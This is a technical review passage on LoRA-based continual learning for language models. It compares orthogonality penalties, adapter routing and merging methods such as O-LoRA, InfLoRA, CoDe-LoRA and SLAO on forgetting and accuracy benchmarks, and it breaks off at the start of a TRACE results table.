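Wang and colleagues also checked whether the penalty protects old tasks in the way they intended. When they trained on a new task, the model's loss on samples from earlier tasks changed less with a penalty weight of 0.5 than with a weight of 0. On T5-base, the penalty also reduced how far the hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, moved on old samples in both halves of the model. The hidden states moved more in later layers than in early ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early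 layers holding general knowledge that all the tasks use.

Both results are plots without printed numbers, and neither separates the effect of an update's direction from the effect of its size. Training can lower the penalty just by shrinking the new adapter's columns, and a smaller update disturbs old tasks less regardless of its direction. A better control would shrink the unpenalized adapter to the size of the penalized one before comparing the two.

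### How much overlap the penalty removes

Liu and colleagues measured $\rho_t$, the share of an update that lies in the input directions used by earlier adapters, which does not depend on the update's size. With T5-large on order 1 of the standard benchmark, the orthogonality penalty cut this share from 5.05–5.63% to 0.47–0.64%, so it does change the direction of the updates.

Some of the 5% would arise by chance. For rank 10 in a space of width 1,024, simple arithmetic gives an expected overlap of $10(t-1)/1024$ between random directions at task $t$:

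| New task | Directions already in use | Overlap expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 10 | 0.98% |
| Third | 20 | 1.95% |
| Fourth | 30 | 2.93% |

Without the penalty, overlap was above chance, but by the fourth task it was less than twice the chance level. With the penalty, it was below chance for every task. Even without the penalty, about 95% of each update lay outside the earlier directions. The excess over chance might come from knowledge the tasks share, or just from the input directions that dominate any English text.

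It's a little surprising that removing such a small overlap would matter much. The overlap is larger as a share of the update's length, because the square root of 5% is 22%, and the penalty cut that share from 22–24% to 7–8%. The overlapping part might cause most of the harm, or the penalty might help mainly by limiting the size of the updates. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because Liu and colleagues don't report forgetting or final accuracy for the run without the penalty.

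Removing the orthogonality penalty raised mean next-task forward transfer, the accuracy on the next task before any training on it, from 43.70 to 49.45. The researchers conclude that orthogonality suppresses parts of the update that would have helped later tasks.

That average comes from very few measurements. Order 1 has four tasks, so there are three steps to a next task. The two runs should be identical at the first step, because they share a seed and the penalty has no earlier adapter to act on. If the average covers all three steps, the runs must differ by about 8.6 points on average over the other two. This is a large effect, but it was measured on only two steps and one seed.

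Higher accuracy before training also doesn't guarantee higher final accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' runs on the same task order, the penalty raised final accuracy from 66.0 to 75.4. The penalty can therefore reduce transfer to the next task and still raise final accuracy, because it preserves more accuracy than it loses in transfer.

### InfLoRA's four ways to choose directions

The clearest test of orthogonality comes from image classification. Liang and Li compared four ways of choosing the frozen factor $B_t$, training only $A_t$ each time. The four variants therefore have the same number of trainable weights and differ only in which input directions the adapter can respond to. The table gives their final accuracy on ImageNet-R.

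| How $B_t$ is chosen | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 72.49 | 67.38 | 56.17 |
| Main directions of the new task's inputs | 67.01 | 57.91 | 40.73 |
| Random directions, minus the old tasks' subspace | 75.94 | 74.61 | 68.79 |
| Main directions of the new inputs, minus the old tasks' subspace (InfLoRA) | 77.52 | 75.65 | 71.01 |

Making random directions orthogonal to the old tasks' subspace adds 3.5 points with 5 tasks and 12.6 with 20. Choosing orthogonal directions that also suit the new task adds only 1.0 to 2.2 points more. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding the old tasks' subspace, and that benefit grows with the number of tasks.

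Choosing directions for the new task without removing the old subspace is worse than choosing them at random, by 15 points with 20 tasks. Images from old and new tasks pass through the same pretrained network, so their inputs to a layer probably share their main directions. Ten random directions in a space of width 768 capture about $10/768 = 1.3\%$ of a typical input's squared length. The ten main directions of the new inputs capture much more, probably for the old inputs too, so every change to $A_t$ strongly affects the old tasks.

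The accuracies on individual tasks fit this explanation. Random directions with the old subspace removed had the lowest accuracy on the latest task, because nothing ensures that they respond to its inputs. The two variants that ignore the old subspace did better on that task but much worse on earlier ones.

This is good evidence that orthogonality to old inputs prevents forgetting, at least in image classifiers. It doesn't apply directly to O-LoRA, which pushes new adapters to be orthogonal to old adapters and only indirectly to old inputs.

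### Applying orthogonality after training

Liu and colleagues also tested orthogonality when merging adapters. They merged each task's update in turn into a running adapter for T5-large, using singular value decomposition to reduce the result to rank 8 after each merge. Some variants first removed the part of the new update that overlapped with the running adapter, either on the output side only or on both sides. The table gives the accuracy of the merged adapter alone, averaged over three seeds. In the first three rows, training on each task started from the running adapter. In the last three, each task's adapter was trained on the base model without the others.

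| Training | Projection before merging | Standard, order 1 | 15 tasks, order 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the running adapter | None | 76.7 | 66.3 |
| From the running adapter | Output side | 76.2 | 65.7 |
| From the running adapter | Both sides | 74.9 | 63.9 |
| Separately | None | 41.9 | 11.1 |
| Separately | Output side | 51.3 | 22.0 |
| Separately | Both sides | 58.0 | 47.0 |

When the adapters were trained separately, projecting the output side added 11 points on 15 tasks, and projecting the input side as well added another 25. This agrees with the theory that input-side separation protects more than output-side separation. But when each update was trained on top of the earlier ones, projection made the result slightly worse, and projecting both sides did more harm than projecting one. Such an update probably includes corrections to directions that earlier tasks use, and projection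 removes those corrections.

Training the adapters separately and then projecting them was still far worse than training them in sequence. Orthogonality can reduce interference between separately trained adapters, but it can't make them work well when added together. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse in performance to the merged block never having been trained as a whole, which left the model unable to answer in the right format.

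The size of the merged updates also matters. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues always removed overlap with the running adapter and varied only the scaling of the sum. Adding each update at full strength gave 60.3 on the standard benchmark, plain averaging gave 73.6, and a scaling based on the square root of the number of tasks gave 75.6. By Pythagoras, four orthogonal updates of equal length add up to one twice as long, so even perfectly orthogonal updates move the model further from its starting point as tasks accumulate. The square-root scaling keeps that distance roughly constant.

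### Does a higher rank bring back forgetting?

A higher-rank adapter has more directions that can overlap with earlier adapters, so changing the rank also tests how much overlap the penalty can control. Wang and colleagues ran O-LoRA on T5-base and got average accuracies of 73.0 at rank 2, 73.3 at rank 4, 73.1 at rank 8 and 74.2 at rank 16. Their comparison of model sizes lists T5-base at 74.7, higher than any of these, so the differences between ranks are probably within the noise.

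Other methods are more sensitive to rank. In *ELLA*, Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a looser penalty on T5-large and got 74.5, 75.4, 79.9 and 77.1 at the same four ranks. They attribute the fall at rank 16 to overfitting. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) found the best trade-off at rank 32 and overfitting above it.

On LLaMA2-7B, *DATA* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA, which has no orthogonality penalty, learns new tasks better at higher ranks but forgets more, while at low ranks forgetting barely changes. *DATA* therefore combines a high-rank adapter for task-specific knowledge with a low-rank one for shared knowledge. O-LoRA's curve may be flat because its penalty cancels the extra forgetting at higher ranks. However, these experiments used different models, and T5-base may not need many directions for four easy tasks.

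### Collisions between individual weights

Several later methods are based on a different explanation of forgetting. In N-LoRA, the explanation is parameter collision, which happens when two tasks change the same weight. The method encourages sparse updates, with most entries close to zero, so that collisions are rare. If two adapters each change an independently chosen tenth of the weights, only about 1% of the weights change in both.

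Adapters that change different weights are not necessarily orthogonal. Suppose an old adapter changes only the weight in row 1 and column 1, and a new one changes only the weight in row 1 and column 2. Both write to the first output coordinate, and the new adapter changes the output for any old input with a nonzero second coordinate. A sparse update will probably disturb old tasks less, but this may be because it is small.

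In reruns by Liu and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, N-LoRA forgot less than O-LoRA on TRACE, but it also learned the tasks less well to begin with. A penalty on the size of updates would have the same effect. Supporting the collision account specifically would require an experiment that reduces collisions while keeping the size of the updates constant.

Das Biswas and colleagues also compare updates weight by weight, but they let tasks share weights that earlier tasks hardly changed. ELLA adds up all the earlier updates, $W_{past} = \sum_{i<t} A_iB_i$, and penalizes

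$$\|\Delta W_t \odot W_{past}\|_F^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. (The paper writes the product with an asterisk, and this is the reading that works for matrices of any shape.) If earlier tasks changed one weight by 3 and another by 0.1, a new change of 1 costs 9 on the first weight and 0.01 on the second. The idea is that large changes are specific to a task, while small ones reflect general patterns that a new task can safely reuse.

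ELLA scored 79.9 on the standard benchmark and 73.6 on 15 tasks with T5-large, compared with 71.6 and 65.3 for O-LoRA in the same paper. But those O-LoRA scores are about 4 points below the 2023 originals, which Liu and colleagues closely reproduced. Against the original scores, ELLA's lead is about 4 points on each benchmark instead of 8. Without ELLA's penalty, loss rose sharply on more batches of old data, but Das Biswas and colleagues show this only in a histogram and don't report accuracy for that run.

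The ELLA paper also claims that its method needs less storage than O-LoRA, 4.19 MB compared with 31.46 MB. But 4.19 MB is the size of one $1024 \times 1024$ matrix at four bytes per number, and T5-large has 144 query and value matrices to adapt. Storing the summed updates for all of them would take about 600 MB. A user who keeps the original model can avoid storing these updates by subtracting its weights from the merged weights.

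### Noise in later adapters

Yang and colleagues argue that forgetting comes from noise in later adapters, which they define as components that matter little to the new task but interfere with old ones. They trained a model on Amazon reviews and then on Yahoo questions, and deleted the least important components from one update or the other. Deleting a moderate share of the Yahoo update raised accuracy on Amazon reviews, while deleting parts of the Amazon update always lowered it.

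This is consistent with noise, but also with forgetting caused by overlap, because removing part of what interferes with a task should help that task. The plot shows only accuracy on Amazon reviews, so we can't tell from it whether the deleted components were useful for Yahoo questions.

SLoRA turns the idea into a method. After each task, it applies a singular value decomposition to the update and keeps the $c$ strongest components. To choose $c$, it compares the update's top $c$ output directions, $U_c$, with those of the pretrained weight matrix, $U_{ref,c}$:

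$$\phi_c = \|U_{ref,c}^\top U_c\|_F^2$$

It then picks the $c$ with the highest $\phi_c$. As printed, this rule always picks the largest candidate, because increasing $c$ only adds squared dot products to the sum. Either the code normalizes the score, for example by dividing it by $c$, or the list of candidates determines how much SLoRA deletes.

Whatever the rule does in practice, SLoRA performs well on TRACE. It scored 60.2 with Llama3.1-8B and 59.2 with Qwen2.5-7B, 7 to 8 points above the baseline without a penalty. On the first four TRACE tasks with Llama3-8B, it cut forgetting from 9.3 to 4.8 points, and its average scores right after training were about the same as the baseline's (61.2 against 60.6). This is the best evidence that a method can reduce forgetting without making the model learn new tasks less well, which O-LoRA failed to do in the same setup.

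In an ablation of which components SLoRA keeps, those best aligned with the pretrained matrix gave an average of 58.9 on four TRACE tasks, intermediate ones gave 57.8, and the least aligned gave 55.3. If alignment helps, adapters for different tasks should concentrate on the same output directions, the main ones of the pretrained matrix. The O-LoRA equation as published instead pushes them toward different output directions. SLoRA's results therefore suggest that output-side separation isn't necessary, but they provide little evidence about the input side.

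### Changing the form of the update

CLoRA and OLieRA keep a subspace constraint but change what it applies to. CLoRA uses a single adapter for all tasks and constrains its null space, the inputs on which the update has no effect, to limit changes to the layer's output. Because this adapter is not frozen between tasks, CLoRA has more room to learn but less protection against forgetting, which would explain why it learned and forgot more than O-LoRA in the TRACE reruns by Liu and colleagues.

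OLieRA, by Cao and Wu, multiplies each weight by its own factor. To first order, this changes the matrix by $W \odot (A_tB_t)$, so large weights change more than small ones and zero weights stay at zero. The aim is to preserve the structure of the pretrained weights while keeping tasks in separate subspaces.

When adapters change $W$ by elementwise multiplication, orthogonal output factors don't guarantee orthogonal updates. Suppose the first column of $W$ is $(1,3)^\top$, and two adapters both read the first input coordinate, with $A_1 = (1,1)^\top$ and $A_2 = (1,-1)^\top$. These output factors are orthogonal, but the changes to the first column of $W$ are $(1,3)^\top$ and $(1,-3)^\top$, whose dot product is $1 - 9 = -8$. So even if OLieRA beats O-LoRA, this wouldn't show that orthogonality matters. Comparing OLieRA with and without its own orthogonality penalty would be a better test.

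### When tasks are related and when they conflict

Researchers disagree most sharply about which tasks orthogonality hurts. Liu and colleagues say that it does more harm as tasks become more similar, because similar tasks have more to share. Yang and colleagues say instead that O-LoRA does well on the standard benchmark because the tasks there are closely aligned. The orthogonality penalty helps on that benchmark and hurts on the more varied TRACE, which fits Yang and colleagues' explanation better.

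Both could be right, because similar inputs don't always need similar answers. Amazon and Yelp reviews call for the same kind of answer, so an adapter for one should help with the other. But three of the four tasks in the standard benchmark ask for the topic of a text, each with a different list of labels. An adapter that learns to give questions about sport a Yahoo label could easily give a news story about sport a Yahoo label too. In that case, similar inputs make the conflict worse, and keeping the adapters orthogonal protects the old labels. Liu and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the average embeddings of 200 inputs per task, which can't distinguish these cases.

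Chen, Zeng and colleagues, in *JANUS-LORA*, defend strict separation because an update that outputs zero on past inputs protects old tasks however badly they conflict with the new one. They argue that LoRA methods often don't achieve this because training changes the two factors independently. If so, poor results with orthogonal adapters may mean the constraint wasn't met, and loosening it would make results worse. In InfLoRA's four-way test, the variants that enforced separation most exactly forgot least, which supports strict separation.

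But exact separation can leave the adapter little input to learn from. *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* points out that when tasks are correlated, the directions that old tasks don't use may be nearly inactive for the new task too. Suppose the new task's inputs have length 10, but their component outside the stored directions has length 1. The adapter then needs weights ten times larger to have the same effect on the output than if it could use the whole input. These larger weights also amplify any small part of the old inputs that the stored directions missed, so separation may protect closely related old tasks less than its threshold suggests.

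The strictest methods can also forget little because they learn very little. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, SD-LoRA, which freezes the directions it has learned and adjusts only their strength, had almost no forgetting on the first four TRACE tasks. But its scores right after training averaged 43.2, compared with 60.6 for the baseline without a penalty.

*Continual Fine-Tuning with Provably Accurate and Parameter-Free Task Retrieval* (2026) applies the orthogonality constraint to only part of each new update. That part adds new directions, which must be orthogonal to the earlier ones. The other part reuses the frozen directions of earlier adapters through small trainable matrices $S_i$, giving terms of the form $A_iS_iB_i$. For example, a sarcasm detector could reuse a review task's direction for praise.

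This avoids having to choose between sharing and protection only if the model applies the new mixture to the new task alone. Since $A_iS_iB_i$ acts on the same input directions as the old adapter, adding it for every input would change the answers on old reviews. The method therefore has to retrieve the right adapter for each input, a step that O-LoRA and InfLoRA were designed to avoid.

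## Whether the method must know which task it is handling

During training, a method may need to know when one task ends and the next begins, and during use it may need to know which task each request belongs to. O-LoRA and InfLoRA need only the task boundaries during training.

### Boundaries in training, names in use

O-LoRA uses task boundaries to decide when to start a new adapter, and InfLoRA uses them to fix $B_t$ and update its memory. Wang and colleagues list O-LoRA's need for task identity during training as a limitation.

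Missing a task boundary or signaling a false one would both hurt. If nobody signals that the data has moved from reviews to news topics, the same adapter keeps training and can overwrite what it learned about reviews, because the penalty applies only between different adapters. If someone signals a boundary halfway through the reviews, the second half gets its own adapter, which has to avoid directions that were useful for the first half.

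Progressive Prompts also needs the task label at inference, because it appends each new task's prompt to the earlier ones and has to load the right set for each question. Wang and colleagues argue that this amounts to a separate model per task, with no good choice of model for an unseen task.

Each benchmark input gives the model an instruction and a list of allowed answers. These usually narrow down the task a lot, though all the sentiment tasks share one instruction. A router can use the same information.

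### The cost of adding every adapter

O-LoRA and InfLoRA do not need task names because they add all the adapters together, so every input passes through every adapter. *Latent-LoRA* gives a good measure of how much this hurts performance, because it tests its adapters on T5-large both summed and routed. The table shows average scores after fifteen tasks, with forgetting (the average drop from a task's best score to its final one) in brackets.

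| Task sequence | O-LoRA, summed | Latent-LoRA, summed | Latent-LoRA, routed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperNI, first order | 27.9 (17.2) | 33.3 (12.9) | 48.6 (0.0) |
| SuperNI, second order | 33.4 (11.1) | 35.9 (8.8) | 49.8 (0.0) |
| 15 classification tasks, first order | 71.3 (3.4) | 70.1 (3.0) | 80.0 (0.6) |
| 15 classification tasks, second order | 71.6 (4.2) | 73.2 (4.0) | 79.9 (0.7) |

Routing adds 7 to 15 points over summing the adapters. On the first SuperNI order, less forgetting accounts for about 12 of the 15 points. On the first classification order, it accounts for only about 2 of the 10, because the summed adapters scored lower even when each task was at its best. Summing lets later adapters disturb earlier tasks, and earlier adapters probably interfere with new tasks too.

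The orthogonality penalty helps when the adapters are summed. Removing it in *Latent-LoRA* lowers the summed score from 33.3 to 16.7 on the first SuperNI order and from 70.1 to 57.3 on the first classification order. The paper reports no matching run of the routed version without the penalty. If the router nearly always picks one adapter, the penalty probably matters much less for that version.

### GainLoRA's learned gates

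GainLoRA keeps the sum but turns each new adapter down on old tasks. Each adapter's weight $g_i(x)$ comes from a gate, a small neural network that takes the whole input text $x$. A layer that receives the vector $h$ then outputs

$$Wh + \sum_i g_i(x)\,A_iB_ih.$$

The gate averages the text's token embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for each token) and passes the result through a few layers to get a single number $b$. It then computes

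$$f(b) = |2\,\text{sigmoid}(b) - 1|,$$

where the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and 0 to 0.5. So $f(0) = 0$ and $f(2) \approx 0.76$.

The new gate should return 0 on old inputs, but the old data is gone. Liang and Li solve this by applying the idea of gradient projection memory to the gate itself:

1. Store the main directions of the inputs that each gate layer received on past tasks.
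2. Copy every layer except the last from the previous task's gate.
3. Remove the stored directions from the last layer's starting weights, so that $b = 0$ on old inputs.
4. Train the new gate and adapter together, removing the stored directions from every update to the gate.
5. Freeze both.

As with InfLoRA, the stored directions miss a small part of the old inputs, but the gate reduces the harm. If the missed part moves $b$ to 0.1, the gate opens to only 0.05, so the new adapter acts on the old task at a twentieth of its strength.

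In the *Latent-LoRA* comparison on T5-large, GainLoRA scored 46.8 and 47.3 on the two SuperNI orders, compared with 39.0 and 40.0 for InfLoRA, and its forgetting was about 2 points, compared with about 8 for InfLoRA. The gates helped less on the two classification orders, where summed adapters interfered less and GainLoRA led by only 3.2 and 0.9 points.

However, the gates prevent the adapters from being merged into the weights, because the adapters' strengths change with each input. Every task also adds a gate, and the gates need their own protection against forgetting.

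### CoDe-LoRA's router

CoDe-LoRA trains a separate adapter for each task, called an expert, and also maintains one shared adapter. The main text of the paper describes a simple router:

1. After each task, run 10 of its training examples through the frozen base model and average their embeddings. Scale the average to length 1 and store it as the task's prototype.
2. For each new input, compute its embedding and the cosine of its angle to every prototype.
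3. Choose the expert whose prototype has the highest cosine.
4. If that cosine is below 0.75, use the shared adapter instead.

Suppose the prototype for reviews is $(1, 0)$ and the one for news is $(0.6, 0.8)$. An input at $(3, 1)$ has cosines of 0.95 and 0.82, so it goes to the review expert. An input at $(-1, 3)$ has cosines of $-0.32$ and 0.57, so it goes to the shared adapter.

The main results come from a different router, described in the appendix. It uses linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which stores each task's average embedding and one covariance matrix, a table of how embeddings vary within tasks. The router then gives less weight to directions in which inputs vary a lot within the same task. Liu and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 examples per task. They compared both routers on T5-large with a version that always uses the right expert:

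| Router | Misrouted, 4 tasks | Points lost | Misrouted, 15 tasks | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 2.03% | 1.43 | 10.07% | 4.74 |
| LDA | 0.15% | 0.10 | 1.24% | 0.20 |

The cosine router mostly confuses similar tasks. It sent 22.7% of MNLI inputs to the RTE expert and 13.0% to the CB expert, and all three tasks involve judging how two sentences are logically related. It also sent 5.1% of Yelp reviews to the Amazon expert, which probably did less harm because both tasks involve classifying the sentiment of a review.

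Even with 100 examples per task, the cosine router was 93.3% accurate on fifteen tasks, below the 94.2% that LDA reached with 10. According to the main text, routing accuracy levels off at around 10 examples, but according to the appendix, the cosine router is still improving at that point.

Falling back to the shared adapter barely helped. With LDA, the router's confidence is almost always above any sensible threshold, so the shared adapter handles at most 0.3% of inputs. With the cosine router, it handles more, but recovers less performance than the routing errors lose. On development data, the best threshold never triggered the fallback.

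The shared adapter could still help. Choosing whichever of the two was right on each example would raise accuracy by 4.7 points on the standard benchmark and 9.5 on fifteen tasks. Liu and colleagues tried many selection rules, including one with 1,480 features, but none reliably captured this gain.

### Where CoDe-LoRA's gain comes from

The separate experts account for most of CoDe-LoRA's improvement over O-LoRA:

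| Model and benchmark | O-LoRA | Shared adapter alone | Routed experts alone | Full CoDe-LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-large, standard | 75.8 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| T5-large, 15 tasks | 69.6 | 65.0 | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 77.0 | 73.0 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, 15 tasks | 67.8 | 59.6 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, TRACE | 44.2 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

On classification tasks, the full method adds the expert's and the shared adapter's scores for each allowed answer, and also corrects for labels that the model favours. When Liu and colleagues gave the expert the same correction, the shared adapter added only 0.13 points on one order of the standard benchmark and 0.77 on one order of the 15-task benchmark. Nearly all of this gain came from CB and COPA, which had 26 and 40 development examples. The correction therefore probably accounts for much of the last column's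 lead on T5.

On the standard benchmark, the routed experts scored 2.1 points below separately trained adapters, which scored 81.4. The LDA router's errors account for only about 0.1 points of that gap. CoDe-LoRA trains each expert on top of the shared adapter, which may have made the experts slightly worse.

### Why the experts hardly forget

On TRACE, CoDe-LoRA and its experts alone both had a backward transfer of 0.0 on all three models tested. The design nearly guarantees this, because training on later tasks changes neither the base model nor the old experts. Old scores can change only if the router starts sending old inputs to a new expert, and TRACE's tasks, which include Chinese posts, Python code and German news, are easy to tell apart. The zero backward transfer therefore mainly shows that routing worked.

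Routing needs frozen parts to get this result. MoLE-CIE, a 2025 method that also routes inputs among adapters, lost 17.2 points on earlier TRACE tasks with Llama-2-7B. Liu and colleagues say that such routers typically drift unless old examples are replayed. CoDe-LoRA avoids drift by computing its embeddings with the frozen base model.

Storage grows with every task. On T5-large, the adapters have 9.4 million parameters after four tasks (1.28% of the model) and 35.4 million after fifteen (4.80%). At this rate, a hundred experts would have about a third as many parameters as the model. O-LoRA trains just as many parameters, but it can merge its adapters into the model's weights.

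Evaluation with the experts is also slower. On T5-large, a pass over the standard benchmark took 43.1 seconds, compared with 30.1 for O-LoRA. Most of the extra time goes into rebuilding the shared adapter as it was when the chosen expert was trained. Training takes 98.4 seconds per task, about the same as O-LoRA's 108.8.

### Latent-LoRA's router

Latent-LoRA has a router that needs no gradient training. It uses the average of an input's token embeddings, taken before the first layer of the model. The adapters sit in later layers, so these averages never change. The router works as follows:

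1. After training on a task, group its training embeddings into five clusters and store each cluster's center and share of the examples.
2. Update one covariance matrix shared by all tasks.
3. For each new input, compute how likely its embedding would be under each task's clusters, and turn these likelihoods into probabilities $p(t \mid x)$ that sum to 1.
4. Mix the adapters in those proportions, $R(x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,R_t$, where $R_t$ is the small matrix trained for task $t$.

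Several clusters help when a task contains different kinds of input, such as short factual questions and long passages. Fitting takes 2 to 5 seconds per task on a CPU.

The paper reports routing accuracy only as plots. The router gives the correct task a probability close to 1 on almost all SuperNI inputs, but this probability varies more on a few of the fifteen classification tasks. This matches the forgetting scores, which are 0.01 on SuperNI and 0.57 to 0.73 on classification.

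Averaging embeddings throws away word order and dilutes short instructions. A 20-token instruction before a 400-token passage makes up less than 5% of the average. The router might confuse two tasks that use the same documents, such as labeling their topic and judging their tone. *Latent-LoRA* lists overlapping tasks as a limitation.

On Llama-2-7B, each task's adapter has about 66,000 trainable parameters, compared with 4.2 million for ordinary rank-8 LoRA. But the method also stores one covariance matrix shared by all tasks, which has $4096 \times 4096 \approx 16.8$ million entries, so it saves storage only when there are several tasks.

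### Merging into one running adapter

Qiao and Mahdavi (2026), in *Merge before Forget*, avoid both routing and growing storage by keeping one running adapter. Their method, SLAO, starts from the first task's adapter and then does the following for each task $t$:

1. Start the new $B_t$ from an orthonormal basis for the rows of the last trained $B$, and the new $A_t$ from the last trained $A$.
2. Train both factors on the new task.
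3. Replace the running $B$ with $B_t$, and move the running $A$ part of the way towards $A_t$:

$$A_{run} \leftarrow A_{run} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}(A_t - A_{run})$$

The running $A$ moves 71% of the way on the second task and 26% on the fifteenth.

The "orthogonal initialization" in this method is very different from O-LoRA's constraint. The rows of the new $B_t$ are orthogonal to one another but span the same subspace as the previous task's rows. Qiao and Mahdavi treat the two factors differently because, in fifteen adapters trained separately on Llama-2-7B-chat, the input-side factors were much more alike across tasks than the output-side ones. Part of that similarity could come from the random starting values of $B$, if all fifteen runs shared them.

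The table gives their scores on Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Method | Standard | 15 tasks | SuperNI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One adapter reused for every task | 76.0 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| O-LoRA | 77.2 | 73.5 | 25.9 |
| InfLoRA | 79.6 | 69.8 | 19.3 |
| SLAO | 80.4 | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| Joint training | 80.9 | 78.1 | 45.2 |

SLAO's lead is small on classification, where even a reused adapter does well in this setup, and large on SuperNI. Most of its performance comes from starting each task where the last one ended. When each task started from a random initialization instead, it scored 65.7, 59.6 and 31.1.

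InfLoRA scores 6.6 points below O-LoRA on SuperNI here but 7 to 11 points above it in the *Latent-LoRA* comparison. Qiao and Mahdavi attribute InfLoRA's weak results to its memory threshold, which needs manual tuning. The two comparisons also use different models, so neither result shows which method is better on text.

SLAO is hard to compare with the routed methods because the papers report very different scores for the same baseline. On SuperNI with Llama-2-7B models, O-LoRA scored about 41 in *Latent-LoRA* and 26 in *Merge before Forget*. Latent-LoRA beat O-LoRA by 13 to 14 points, and SLAO beat it by 11. CoDe-LoRA's experiments compare both approaches in one setup. There, a single running adapter scored 4 to 14 points lower than routed experts on the benchmarks in the table above, though its merging rule differed from SLAO's.

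SLAO doesn't need task labels at inference, and it stores only the running merged adapter and the last trained one. During training, it still needs to know when each task ends, because it merges the adapters at that point.

### Streams without clear boundaries

A company that trains its model on each week's support tickets may have no clear task boundaries at all. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, propose a method called FiUni that infers them from the data. For each incoming batch, it collects the inputs $x$ to a few layers and the error signals $\delta$, and finds the main directions of each. If $V$ and $U$ hold those directions as orthonormal columns, the similarity of batches $i$ and $j$ is

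$$s = \frac{\|U_i^\top U_j\|_F^2 + \|V_i^\top V_j\|_F^2}{2r},$$

where $r$ is the number of directions in each. It runs from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (all shared).

FiUni compares each batch with every stored subspace and takes the highest similarity. If the similarity is above an upper threshold, FiUni keeps training the matching adapter. If it is below a lower threshold, FiUni creates a new adapter from the batch's directions. If it is in between, FiUni adds a few new directions to the closest adapter. Two batches in a row must give the same result before FiUni reuses an adapter or creates a new one, so that one odd batch doesn't trigger a change.

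Because the error signals depend on the correct answers, FiUni can in principle separate two tasks that use the same texts with different labels. A router can't do this at inference, when the answers are unknown. Han and colleagues report that FiUni is competitive with methods that are given the task boundaries and has fewer trainable parameters.

FiUni's inferred tasks don't always match human labels. When it reuses an adapter, it trains that adapter further, so a task can overwrite an earlier one that FiUni grouped with it. FiUni also sums its adapters in use, so it solves the boundary problem but not the interference between adapters.

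Older detectors used simpler signals. *LargeMonitor* (2026) describes methods that add an expert when new data looks unlikely under the existing ones, and criticizes them for detecting a change without identifying its cause. The cause matters because a change in writing style may not require a new adapter, while a new set of labels probably does.

### Requests that mix tasks or match none

A user might ask the model to summarize a complaint and label its topic in the same request. CoDe-LoRA would pick one expert, and Latent-LoRA might mix two adapters at half strength, a combination the model wasn't trained on. GainLoRA could in principle open both gates fully, since its weights don't have to sum to 1. The benchmarks can't show which works best, because each of their examples belongs to one task.

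Inputs that match no task are a bigger problem for routers that turn likelihoods into probabilities. Take two tasks whose embeddings are centered at 0 and 2 on a line, each with variance 1. An input at 1.5 belongs to the second task with probability 0.73. An input at 10 is far from both tasks, but the router assigns it to the second with probability above 0.9999999. The router's confidence can therefore rise as an input moves away from every task, which may be why CoDe-LoRA's fallback is rarely triggered with LDA.

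A better check would use the input's likelihood under each task, before converting these likelihoods to task probabilities. If the input were unlikely under every task, the system could switch off all adapters and use the original model. Routed methods can do this because they keep the base model separate. With merged adapters, this requires a saved copy of the original weights.

Merging also changes how the model processes unrelated text. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trained a 48-layer model on seven tasks and measured how far its internal representations of general math and code inputs moved. Merging a new LoRA adapter after each task moved the math representations by 64% and the code representations by 35%, while reusing one adapter moved them by 97% and 39%. With both methods, the drift kept growing as tasks accumulated. The adapters were apparently ordinary LoRA,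 so an orthogonality constraint might have reduced the drift.

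## General knowledge and instruction following after sequential tuning

A customized model also gets requests that none of its training tasks covered. Wang and colleagues tested how well a model handles such requests after O-LoRA training, using MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a broad mix of instructions, and then trained it on the four classification tasks of the standard benchmark. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU and on the trained tasks after the last task.

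| Model | MMLU | Trained tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.4 | |
| After Alpaca | 37.5 | |
| After Alpaca and the sequence, one reused adapter | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| After Alpaca and the sequence, new adapters without the penalty | 28.6 | 33.1 |
| After Alpaca and the sequence, O-LoRA | 33.6 | 76.8 |

Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The model with the reused adapter did no better than that. The Alpaca model scored 12.5 points above chance. After training on the four tasks, O-LoRA was still 8.6 points above chance, compared with 3.6 for separate adapters without the orthogonality penalty. However, O-LoRA finished 0.8 points below the original LLaMA-7B, so it had lost the entire MMLU gain from Alpaca tuning.

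LLaMA-7B started only 9.4 points above chance, so its score had little room to fall. The paper's main text also doesn't make clear whether Wang and colleagues counted the Alpaca adapter as an earlier adapter. If they did, O-LoRA's penalty directly pushed new adapters to be orthogonal to it, and the result is weaker evidence about knowledge in the pretrained weights.

MMLU is also a poor measure of instruction following, because the model only has to pick an answer. A model could know the right option and still reply to a request for an email with a topic label. Answering in the wrong format could also have caused the low scores, if a model that had just learned to answer with labels like "Sports" sometimes failed to give a letter.

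### How TRACE measures retained abilities

TRACE covers more abilities. Wang and colleagues tested each model on general tasks before and after training on its eight tasks, and defined the General Ability Delta as the average change over $M$ general tests:

$$\Delta R^G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(R^G_{\text{after},i} - R^G_{\text{before},i}\right)$$

The evaluation used six tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school math problems), BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks), TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and PIQA (everyday common sense). The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

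| Test | Before | One reused adapter | Full fine-tuning | Replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
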